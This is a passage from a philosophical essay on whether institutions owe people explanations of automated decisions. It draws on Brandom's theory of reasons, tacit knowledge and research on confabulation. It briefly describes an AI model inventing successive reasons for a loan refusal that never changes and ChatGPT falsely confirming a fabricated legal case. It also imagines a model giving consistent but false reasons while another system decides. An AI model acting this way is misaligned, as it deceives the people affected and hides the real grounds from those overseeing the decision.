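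In step 2, "answer" can mean having one's say or being able to change a wrong result. A language model makes it easy to give people their say, since it can supply reasons for almost anything. But people have a claim to know what actually produced the result only if "answer" means being able to change it when it is wrong.

### Judging results instead of reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that people have good reasons to want explanations but doubts that they can get them. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her short loan history. She may still want to know why loan history counts. It may show how responsibly people borrow, or it may only correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for refusing her. To answer her, somebody has to give the reason for using that factor. Taylor suggests that asking an automated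 system for that reason is like asking a cloud why it rained.

This supports step 4, but Taylor doesn't go on to step 5. Taylor would instead drop step 2's demand for reasons and judge automated systems by what they do. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing anything about how it works.

One reply is that the lender has reasons even if the model has none. Taylor answers that companies often keep their reasons hidden too. But a law can end that secrecy. A lender can say why it lets the model use loan history, even if its only reason is that loan history predicts repayment. The applicant can then object that a factor can predict repayment and still be an unfair proxy for wealth.

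A bigger problem with judging by results is that many injustices show up only in groups. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb for this in American employment law. If a firm hires 50 of every 100 men who apply but only 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. This is below the rule's 80% threshold, so the firm has to justify its procedure. The rule uses results to decide when to demand reasons, not as a substitute for them. Group figures also won't help a woman the firm wrongly rejects if its overall hiring looks fair. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

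Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue against three proposed rights: a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each either adds nothing, requires an explanation nobody can supply, or serves its purpose less well than some other measure would. Where an explanation adds nothing or another measure works better, the objection applies to step 2, because people can get what they need without questioning anyone's reasons. Where nobody can supply the explanation, the objection applies to the move from step 4 to step 5, because it seems odd to call a decision illegitimate for lacking something it could never have had.

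Karlan and Kugelberg's objection that explanation can be impossible is the weaker of their two. An institution that cannot explain a decision made with one system can often use another system, or none, as Vredenburgh's right would require in the most serious cases. Their other objection is harder to answer. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. It is difficult to know how rare they are, since an error that only an explanation would reveal stays hidden when nobody explains. Still, those who want the right have the burden of showing that there are many such cases.

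Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right to an explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar social and scientific policies. This objection doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's argument, which covers opaque bureaucracies as much as algorithms.

People who value results over explanations usually cite medicine, where most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that governing power often lacks: researchers can measure how well a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. The case for judging by results is strongest where someone can observe them. A hospital that uses a retinal network to predict heart disease can follow its patients and see whether the predictions come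 true, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts a new offence never finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

### A hiring decision

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) oppose the right on the same ground Vredenburgh uses to defend it. They argue that an explanation can help people speak up for themselves only if it is *reliable*, meaning it tracks the truth, and *verifiable*, meaning others can check it independently. Both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended situations, where decision-makers have to discover the correct criteria rather than set them in advance.

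Suppose a small firm is hiring its first head of customer research, a job that nobody there has done. It sets the criteria beforehand: five years' experience, a relevant degree and a good score on a written test. Anna has seven years' experience and the best score, while Ben has two years' experience. The firm hires Anna and sends Ben a letter that he can check line by line.

Now suppose the firm lets its interviewers work out what the job needs during the interviews. Ben points out that the firm never surveys the customers who left. The interviewers realise that they need somebody who notices such gaps, and they hire him. When Anna asks why, they say that Ben showed better judgment, which she has no way to check. This reason may also be unreliable, because the interviewers settled on the criterion while they were warming to Ben, and his manner may have swayed them more than they know. But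 if the firm had promised every applicant a reason they could check, the interviewers would have had to keep to the original list. If they were right about what the job needs, they would then have hired the weaker candidate.

Cordasco and Véliz see the same structure in AI. A model trained on the records of past employees might find that an unlisted combination of traits predicts success. The firm could restrict the model to listed traits, which would make its letters easier to check but might make its choices worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to detailed explanation. They think people are still sometimes owed a detailed explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. For instance, if Anna suspects that the interviewers preferred a man, fairness may give her a claim to an explanation that self-advocacy does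 not.

The conflict is real, but the objection depends on criteria discovered during hiring picking better people. The firm can hardly tell whether they do in a case like this, because Anna never does the job and nobody can compare her work with Ben's. A company that hires thousands of people for the same job could test its criteria, but it would then have less need to discover new ones for each hire.

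The firm could also explain to Anna the rules it used. It could say that it let the interviewers revise the criteria because the job was new, and that they came to value the ability to spot gaps in evidence. She could dispute both the policy and the criterion. But she could not have prepared for a criterion that didn't exist when she applied, so she loses one part of informed self-advocacy whatever the firm says.

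### Whether results favour explanation

Some supporters of explanation accept, for the sake of argument, that only results matter. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (*Minds and Machines*) that explainable systems often produce better results. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate model improves results only if that person knows when to follow it.

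Advice from an accurate AI often doesn't improve people's decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when the model disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

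The evidence that explanations would help is weaker. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, showing people which features mattered, or what change would have altered the output, made little or no difference. But Buijsman argues that these tools didn't give people any real understanding of the model, so the studies can't show what understanding would do. When researchers in a few experiments designed explanations to make the AI's answer easier to check, people relied on the AI less blindly and did better.

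In the hotel experiment, the model alone would have been right 86% of the time, so if only results mattered, the obvious remedy would be to remove the people. Buijsman's argument therefore applies where a human has to stay in charge, as is common in high-stakes uses. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, its results are no reason to reject it.

Buijsman's other argument is that explanations help institutions correct mistakes over time. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and still dispute the reasoning, for instance if the bank treats a year spent caring for a parent as a sign of unreliability. An account of the reasoning would reveal that mistake, which data and accuracy figures would not, and the bank could then stop repeating it. Buijsman concludes that the institution must be able to explain the *decision*. It can do this even with an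 opaque model, as long as the model only supports people who reach and explain the decision themselves.

### What counts as the basis

Few of these writers reject step 1, at least for institutions people cannot avoid. Taylor and other critics reject step 2. Step 3 is the most disputed, because even the argument's supporters disagree about what the "basis" of a decision is.

Zerilli and colleagues, whose work Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, note that a judge's upbringing or mood may influence a ruling without appearing in it, and that nobody demands that judges disclose such influences. Litigants argue with the reasons in the judgment, and Zerilli and colleagues think AI should face the same standard. Lazar says that officials can explain what procedure they followed and what evidence they used without examining their private motives. If "basis" means grounds of this kind, step 4 is rarely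 true, because nearly every institution has some grounds it can state.

Those grounds may be very general, though. Suppose a bank says that it refused an applicant because its model predicts she will default, and that the model is right about nine people in ten. She can question how the bank tested the model, or whether nine in ten is good enough. But she will probably want to argue that the model is wrong about her. To do that, she has to know what in her application counted against her, which the bank's general grounds don't include. If nobody can tell her, she can only dispute the bank's policy, not its decision about her.

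## Whether a machine can answer for its decision in conversation

An applicant who wants to dispute the bank's decision needs someone to respond to her, and the bank could give that job to a language model. The model can answer her questions, state a reason and respond to her objections. Whether it has actually given her a reason depends on what giving a reason involves. On that question, much of the debate about AI relies on the work of two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

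### Rain this afternoon

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars argued that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the "space of reasons" rather than describing it. In a passage that McDowell quotes, Sellars explains this space as one of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". A thermometer is not in that space, however accurate it is. Brandom developed the idea into a theory of conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons.

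In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Gothenburg, Berman (2026) imagines that Noah thinks it will rain soon and Emma asks him why. In Brandom's terms, Noah undertakes a *commitment* when he tells Emma that rain is coming. He must accept what follows from his claim, such as that the washing on the line will get wet, and he can't also claim that the afternoon will be dry. He also owes Emma a reason if she asks for one.

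Suppose Noah answers that his phone forecasts rain. That gives him an *entitlement* to the claim, and Emma can now rely on it too. She can call off a picnic, and if a friend asks why, she can refer the friend to Noah. Then she sees on the phone that the forecast is for another town. Noah can repair his claim by pointing to dark clouds, or withdraw it. If he withdraws it, Emma loses her reason for cancelling the picnic. People in a conversation keep track of who is committed and entitled to what, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*.

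For Brandom, this is also what it takes to understand a sentence. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) retells his example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child says the right words but doesn't understand what they commit a speaker to.

### The applicant's turn

Suppose the refused applicant puts her question to the bank's language model. The model's output is that her debts are 45% of her income, above the bank's limit of 40%. She replies that the file is out of date. It shows debts of £13,500 against an income of £30,000, but she paid off a £3,900 car loan in March, so the true figure is 32%. Under Brandom's rules, the bank's side must now dispute her claim about the car loan, find another ground for the refusal, or withdraw the refusal.

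The model might apologise and add that the loan applicant has not been in her job long enough. She points out that the bank asks for one year and she has been in the job for three. The model apologises again and produces another reason. Each reply is polite and relevant, but rebutting the reasons never changes the decision. If a loan officer behaved like this, she would suspect that the officer had made the decision first and was now looking for reasons.

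Even an unqualified concession from the model might not help the applicant, because the refusal stays in the bank's records unless the bank has arranged to reopen the application when a reason is withdrawn. By contrast, when Noah withdraws his claim, Emma changes her plans because she was relying on his word.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its answer as a set of commitments. Muhammad tested these by pushing the discussion into morally loaded vocabulary and by stipulating an empirical finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but in Muhammad's judgment it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". This is one reader's interpretation of one answer, so it illustrates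 the worry but doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

Berman recounts an older case in which users did challenge a model. Lawyers for an airline passenger used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and their 2023 brief listed six cases, none of which existed. The lawyers had asked about one of them, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was real. They had asked for a reason, as Brandom's game requires, but the answer gave them false confidence because it came from the same source as the original claim, with no independent check.

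### Tools or players

Some philosophers who work with Brandom's ideas conclude that AI systems are not in the space of reasons. People do use the systems' outputs as premises, for instance when a phone app classifies a mole as harmless and its user decides not to see a doctor. But the app cannot undertake to defend that classification, so these philosophers regard it as a tool that people mistake for something more because it is complicated. They infer that a doctor, who has to be able to give reasons for any diagnosis she passes on, should be wary of a tool whose output nobody can check or understand. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that language models generate candidate moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons, while humans settle what standing those moves have.

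Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to argue the opposite. On this account, a system that can play the game of giving and asking for reasons is in the space of reasons, and the extreme complexity of deep neural networks (networks with many hidden layers) doesn't stop a system from being a rational agent. Marchettoni thinks this reopens the debate about whether algorithms need to be transparent. We accept Noah as a partner in conversation without asking for a map of his brain, so if playing the game is enough, we can accept a model without seeing its hidden calculations.

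Brandom is closer to Marchettoni than to those who see machines only as tools. In an interview with Frápolli and Wischin, *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (2019), he saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't take part in our discursive community, and described them as already "second-class members" of it. He thought the main technical obstacle was that everyday reasoning is *non-monotonic*, meaning that a good inference can turn bad when a new fact arrives. "The forecast is for rain, so it will rain" is a good inference until Emma notices that the forecast is for another town. The interview took place in 2018, before today's chatbots. Language models now readily revise their conclusions when a user adds a fact, so this obstacle looks much smaller than it did.

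Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but considers this only a simulation of assertion. Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in a way that fits it. Children learn to speak among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and hold them to it, whereas training gives a language model statistical regularities about which words go together. On this view, better performance would not turn the simulation into real assertion.

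The weak point here is the distinction between following a rule and behaving regularly, which needs an account of what the first adds to the second. In an earlier paper, *Brandom’s Theory of the Institution of Norms*, Marchettoni (2014) argued that Brandom doesn't have one. Brandom explains norms by the attitudes people take to each other's conduct, and Marchettoni thinks that statements about such attitudes can be translated into statements about dispositions to behave in certain ways. If that is right, anyone who relies on Brandom to deny that language models follow rules, because they show "only" regularities, risks denying it of people too. The objection leaves open whether language models follow rules, but it shows that the case against them is incomplete.

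The applicant's concern is whether anybody will have to stand by what the model outputs, and she doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle whether a machine can answer for its decision.

### Who stands behind the words

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything. They take from Brandom the idea that asserting something is an action, and that whoever asserts it is responsible for it. They add the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. They conclude that a machine's output is not testimony, and that it gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a human being vouches for it. They call this the *testimony gap*, after the "responsibility gap" that philosophers worry about when a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

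They compare AI outputs to Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. You can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as you can from a light sensor. But you are relying on a correlation that someone has checked, and if it fails, you can't blame the parrot.

This comparison makes the testimony gap look narrower than Sparrow and Flenady sometimes suggest. A reliable parrot's call is evidence that something red is present, although they write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" without someone to vouch for them. A better version of their point is that a correlation is useful only to people who have grounds for trusting it, and that a person has to defend those grounds when somebody challenges them. A loan officer who answers "the model said so" has not defended them. Sparrow and Flenady would call this answer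 an attempt to excuse oneself, not a justification.

Their premise that machines can't be responsible also needs defending. They argue that we hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that machines lack the faces and bodies that would let us tell real remorse from pretence. They acknowledge that this is controversial, but point out that any other ground for denying responsibility to machines would support their argument equally well. Their defence is hard to reconcile with Brandom's view, which he gave to Frápolli and Wischin, that being able to feel is not a precondition for taking part in the game. Someone who agrees with Brandom could say that being responsible for a *claim* just means having to defend it or take it back, which leaves open whether a machine could do so.

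For bank loans, it hardly matters whether a model can be responsible for its claims. Even if a future model could be, the applicant would still want the bank to be responsible too, because the bank holds the money and can change the decision. Sambrotta rejects the idea that a chatbot asserts things on somebody else's behalf, because in ordinary use no identifiable person or organisation is behind the content. Here the bank is behind it, and if the bank puts its name on the model's letters, it can hardly disown them when the applicant finds a mistake.

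Sparrow and Flenady think a person may be able to vouch for a system without understanding it, if that person has a record of sound judgment and has watched the system over time and found it reliable. They also think the people who may rely on a system must be able to assess what it is used for. If police treat an algorithm's output as grounds for arresting members of a minority they have long over-policed, an expert's word that the system is reliable doesn't answer the objection to that use. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for claims they had no means of checking. A bank would do this if it made a junior officer sign every refusal produced by a model that nobody at the bank could check.

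### Reasons without a report of causes

Brandom's theory seems to offer a way around the problem of processing that has no verbal form. If a reason is a public move, its worth depends on whether it supports the claim and survives challenge, not on what went on inside the speaker beforehand. A mathematician who first thought of a theorem in a dream can prove it without mentioning the dream. Likewise, a bank's reasons for refusing a loan wouldn't have to describe the processing that led to the refusal.

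This works if the applicant asks whether the bank *should* refuse her, but not if she asks why it *did*. If the bank answers "because of your debts", it normally commits itself to the claim that lower debts would have improved her result, unless she would have been refused anyway for another reason. If her debts made no difference to her score, the bank must withdraw that answer under Brandom's own rules. So a public reason can leave out the inner causes of a decision only if it makes no claim about them, and explanations of decisions nearly always make such claims.

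The trouble gets worse with a fluent model that will defend whatever someone asks it to. Given the applicant's file, it can write a good case for refusing her or for lending to her, depending on the instruction. A barrister can also argue either side, but the court knows that the barrister isn't vouching for the verdict. The judge is, and can't sign two opposite rulings. A model that writes both cases hasn't committed to either decision, however good its arguments are.

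Fluency also makes overstatement easy. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), when speakers claim more than they are entitled to, readers accept the claim as established and draw further conclusions from it, and the speakers never have to answer for those conclusions. If a letter states that an applicant's debts "clearly show" she can't afford a loan, the next lender could rely on that statement.

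A bank could partly address this by keeping a record of everything the model tells applicants and treating each statement as the bank's own. It would then notice if it had told one applicant that debts of 38% were too high and another that they were fine. The basic idea is testable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a numerical measure of "epistemic stability", based on the principle that asserting one thing commits the speaker to others. For example, a model that outputs that Paris is the capital of France must not then deny that Paris is in France.

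But a model's explanations can be consistent and still be false. The model could cite debts as the reason in every letter, never contradict itself, and accept any correction an applicant makes to a figure, while a separate system scores applicants by postcode. Nobody could discover this by talking to the model. The applicant needs the conversation to be connected to the calculation that decided her case.

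### Systems built to explain in dialogue

Berman's thesis starts from a tool that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020. A neural network estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work within six months, and the tool uses the estimate to recommend what support the person should get. It lists ten factors that influenced each assessment, such as how long the person has been unemployed and where they live, but doesn't explain how they contributed. One caseworker told interviewers that you sometimes can't tell "what tilts the scale" when the answer is no.

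Drawing on research in psychology and philosophy, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2019 that explanation among people is a social exchange, in which the explainer picks a few causes to suit what the other person wants to know. In 2023, Slack and colleagues applied this idea to predictive models with a system called TalkToModel. A user types a question in ordinary language, and the system translates it into operations that it runs on the model. A language model handles the wording, but the answer comes from the model that made the prediction.

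Berman studied how people explain their judgments to each other in medical consultations and in an experiment where laypeople discussed AI-assisted personality assessments. People often explained a judgment with an *enthymeme*, an argument that leaves out a premise. For example, someone who says "It will rain, there are dark clouds" leaves out that dark clouds usually bring rain, because the listener can supply that.

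Berman's method produces arguments of this kind from *generalised linear models*, a common type of statistical model. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a prediction. Suppose a bank's formula starts at 300 points, adds 5 for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 10 for every £1,000 of debt, and that the bank lends to anyone with at least 400. An applicant with £30,000 of income and £8,000 of debt gets 300 + 150 − 80 = 370. A typical successful applicant with the same income has £4,000 of debt and gets 410, so the 40-point difference comes entirely from debt.

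The bank can now tell her, "We refused you because your debts are high." She will automatically supply the unstated premise that higher debts lower the score, and will probably also infer that paying off some debt would help. Both are true because the formula gives debt a weight of −10 for everyone, whatever else is in the file. With £3,000 less debt she would reach exactly 400. Berman proves mathematically that the method's explanations invite only inferences that match how the model works.

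Berman also designed rules for the conversation that cover questions with a false assumption or no available answer. If the applicant asked this bank why her age counted against her, a system following such rules could reply that age isn't in the formula. A language model without access to the formula might well explain why age matters to lenders instead.

The evidence from users is limited. Berman held a design workshop with orthopaedic surgeons, using a model that supports decisions about spinal surgery. The workshop indicated that the surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. Berman also cites interviews in which decision-makers strongly preferred natural-language dialogue to fixed explanations and wanted to ask follow-up questions. Neither result shows that people make better decisions after such a conversation, and the studies that Buijsman reviews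 are a reason not to assume that they do.

With a deep network, the unstated premise may be false, since the effect of debt can depend on everything else in the file. Debt might lower the score of most applicants but raise it for those who have repaid several loans on time, because for them it is a sign of experience with credit. "Your debts are high" could then accurately describe what counted against one applicant, while the general rule she infers from it and the advice she passes on to her brother are both wrong. The bank can check any single inference by rerunning the network, as it can with a counterfactual, but it would have to do so for every inference she might draw. With a generalised linear model, it could check them all in advance from the weights.

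Even a simple formula doesn't help if its inputs have no names, as with the retinal photograph. A statement about the weight of one pixel could be perfectly faithful and still give a patient or a doctor nothing to discuss. The most honest reply from a dialogue system attached to the retinal network would often be that it has no answer. Noah can be in the same position. In one version of Berman's example, he has no forecast and has seen no clouds, but he has a strong feeling that rain is coming, formed from sights, sounds and air pressure in a way he can't trace. If Emma asks why he expects rain, Berman thinks Noah should admit that he doesn't know or just say that he has a strong feeling.

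## What it means for reasoning to resist words

Noah cannot say why he expects rain, and nobody can say everything the retinal network picks up in a photograph. People might say that the reasoning in both cases "can't be put into words", but that phrase can mean at least five things.

1. *Nobody has put it into words yet.* In the early 1970s, scientists who could build a new kind of laser knew things that others couldn't learn by reading. The sociologist Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, writes that much of this knowledge was unwritten for no deep reason. Builders might keep secrets, for example, or not realise what a newcomer needed to hear. Similarly, Delavari's group extracted some features that distinguish men's retinas from women's from a network and taught them to people who hadn't noticed them.
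2. *Whoever has it can't report it, but an observer can.* A cyclist stays upright without knowing the physical rules that her movements follow, but a physicist can work them out, as Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, notes. A bank's points formula outputs only a number, but an analyst can read from its weights that every £1,000 of debt costs an applicant 10 points. (Language models can at least produce a report, which makes them a harder case.)
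3. *The language has no term for it.* English speakers could taste what broth and Parmesan have in common before they borrowed the Japanese word "umami". The retinal network might depend on a combination of vessel angle and colour that eye doctors have never had a reason to name.
4. *Any statement short enough to grasp leaves out what matters.* The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that a description of someone's face usually fits millions of other people, yet we can tell that person from all of them at a glance. Engineers could print every calculation a deep network makes about one applicant, but nobody could take it all in, and a one-page summary might omit whatever decided the case.
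5. *It has no content that words could express.* If a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the kick has a cause but doesn't mean anything. One of the numbers inside a neural network may not mean anything either.

Whether an AI system's reasoning can be put into words matters to a bank that has to explain the system's decisions. If it can, but nobody has found the words yet, a court can tell the bank to look for them. If it can't, the bank needs a different kind of explanation or a different system.

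### Knowing how

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in terms of skills. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is true from knowing *how* to do something. Intellectualists think that knowing how is knowledge of facts or rules. Ryle objected that if a chess player had to think of a rule before every intelligent move, choosing the right rule would take intelligence too, so she would need a further rule for that, and so on. At some point she must be able to act intelligently without first thinking of a rule.

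Polanyi used the word *tacit* for this kind of knowledge, which people show in what they do but can't state. A cyclist relies on many small muscle movements while she attends to the ride as a whole. Polanyi thought nobody can rely on something in this way while giving it their full attention. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses. Someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times, listening closely to the sound, loses track of what the word means.

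Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements the cyclist relies on. But she knew how to make these movements before the study, when she couldn't have described them. A beginner can't learn how to coordinate the movements from a list of them, and has to discover this for herself, however good her teacher is.

Following the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg, Malik distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that the person herself can't state what she knows. The strong claim, which Malik attributes to Polanyi, is that nobody could state it under any circumstances. The physicist's analysis of cycling supports only the weak claim. Gary Fenstermacher, a philosopher of education, similarly argued that what a person cannot say may still be formally represented. The file that stores a neural network's weights is likewise a complete formal representation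 of its calculations. Engineers can read out every number in the file, but that would not explain the decision to a refused applicant.

An observer can also describe a process correctly without capturing what anyone knows. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) argues that Collins blurs this distinction. A physicist can write equations for a riderless bicycle that stays upright as it rolls downhill, but the bicycle doesn't know how to balance. Similarly, a researcher may correctly describe what happens inside a model without finding a reason the model acted on.

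Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The laser builders' unwritten tips were mostly *relational*, meaning they were unspoken only because of how people dealt with each other. Balancing on a bicycle is *somatic*, because it depends on the body. *Collective* tacit knowledge is a group's shared sense of what is acceptable. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks judging whether a loaf is good enough takes collective knowledge. So does knowing that a martial artist who wins with a baseball bat hasn't won properly. In Collins's view, people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee".

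Philosophers disagree about whether neural networks have tacit knowledge. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, argues that they mimic the structure of human tacit knowing. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, allows them a thin kind of know-how but insists that "opacity alone is not tacitness". An applicant can leave this dispute open, because she needs someone to be able to say what the network relied on, whether or not it knows anything.

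### False reports of one's own reasons

Unlike the cyclist, who knows she can't explain her balance, people often don't realize that they can't explain a choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known example, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, as an onlooker might, rather than by looking inward.

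Sceptics about self-knowledge often cite this case, but *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that they have misidentified what introspection is supposed to detect. Suppose a shopper chose the last pair because it felt softest, and it felt softest only because she handled it last. "It felt softest" would then be a true report of her motivating reason, although it leaves out the cause of the feeling. Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's other experiments found clear evidence that participants had access to what had influenced them.

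*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) says that no research programme was continuing this work by 2006, although the original article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies. Another weakness of the stocking study is that it could show only that position affected the group, not that any particular shopper was wrong about her own choice.

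Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included those detected in interviews afterwards. The researchers called this effect *choice blindness*.

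The participants who missed a swap justified a choice they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as when they explained their real choices. Some gave reasons that could only be false, such as having chosen a woman for her dark hair when they had picked a blonde. But a few gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. In a later study, *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), researchers secretly switched jams and teas between two tastings, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

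Some participants may have noticed the switch but been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but those interviews were self-reports too, so they don't settle the question. The result also shows only that people can give false reasons without hesitating, not how often they do so in ordinary decisions, where nobody has tampered with the outcome. Still, if a loan officer explains a refusal fluently and sincerely, that doesn't show that the explanation is true.

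### One minute of instruction

Some skills that seem impossible to put into words simply haven't been put into words yet. Egg producers want female chicks separated from males within hours of hatching, and professional sexers do this by examining a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say they often have no idea how they decide. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), professionals estimated that they took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and years to reach their best, which was above 99%.

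Biederman and Shiffrar observed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 photographs. They saw that the bump in that area was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They then wrote a sheet of instructions on where to look, comparing the male bump to a ball or a watermelon.

To test the sheet, they asked 36 students and academics with no experience to sort the photographs by sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading the sheet, and everyone sorted the photographs again. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read the sheet and fell from 59% to 54% among those who didn't. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs, which showed many rare and difficult types.

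The novices could not have taken over the professionals' jobs because, as Biederman and Shiffrar acknowledge, the sheet taught only the visual part of a skill that also demands very deft handling. Professionals with a live chick can squeeze the bump to make its shape clearer, which is impossible with a photograph. They may also need to remember examples of rare types whose shape is misleading.

It is also uncertain whether the professionals had been following the rule on the sheet without realising it. After reading it, the novices tended to get the same photographs wrong as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that both relied on similar shapes. But the professionals also said that they matched chicks to remembered "types" (one counted 45 for each sex), so the rule may be a different way to reach the same answers. LIME's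 simple formulas may likewise match a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them.

The professionals could already partly describe what they saw. Some called the males "round" and the females "pointy", but these words were little use to a novice who didn't know where to look.

### When describing a face makes it harder to recognise

If Polanyi is right that attention to the parts disrupts the whole, putting a perception into words might damage it. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*.

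In 2014 dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan registered in advance. Writing the description straight after the video reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, while writing it 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, reduced them by 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing. The psychologists Laura Mickes and John Wixted objected that the robber was present in every line-up. Describing him may have made people more reluctant to pick anybody, which would lower correct identifications even if their memory was just as good.

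Even if describing a face does impair memory of it, this shows only that a description can interfere with recognition, not that faces have features no words could fit. The difficulty with faces seems to be the amount of detail. Polanyi reports that British police had 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that even this likeness was only one clue among others. A photograph may not be enough either. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

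### What a list of criteria misses

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much stated criteria leave out of people's judgments. They collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as which stories readers upvoted, which academic papers won prizes and which software changes a project accepted. They compared how well three models predicted these judgments on each of 42 tasks.

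One model received only the results of checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. A second model also received a language model's scores on criteria written in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. The third could also read the text. If the third model predicts people's choices better than the second, it has probably learned something that the checks and criteria leave out.

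In predicting upvotes on short stories, the model with written criteria had an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for the full model. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria captured about 57% of the full model's improvement over chance (0.165 of 0.292). The gap was also wide for academic peer review. The researchers were surprised that it was fairly small for jokes, where criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes.

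Adding criteria did not close the gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for stories from 0.607 to only 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that it would not exceed 0.668 however many more were added. Some of the full model's advantage came from irrelevant patterns, which could arise if, for example, readers of one genre vote more. As the researchers controlled for more of these patterns, the full model's AUC fell towards 0.73, which narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

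The estimate of 0.668 assumes that future criteria would come from the same kind of search, which relied heavily on language models to propose them. An experienced editor might think of criteria that such a search would miss. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, although they tested and rejected several other explanations.

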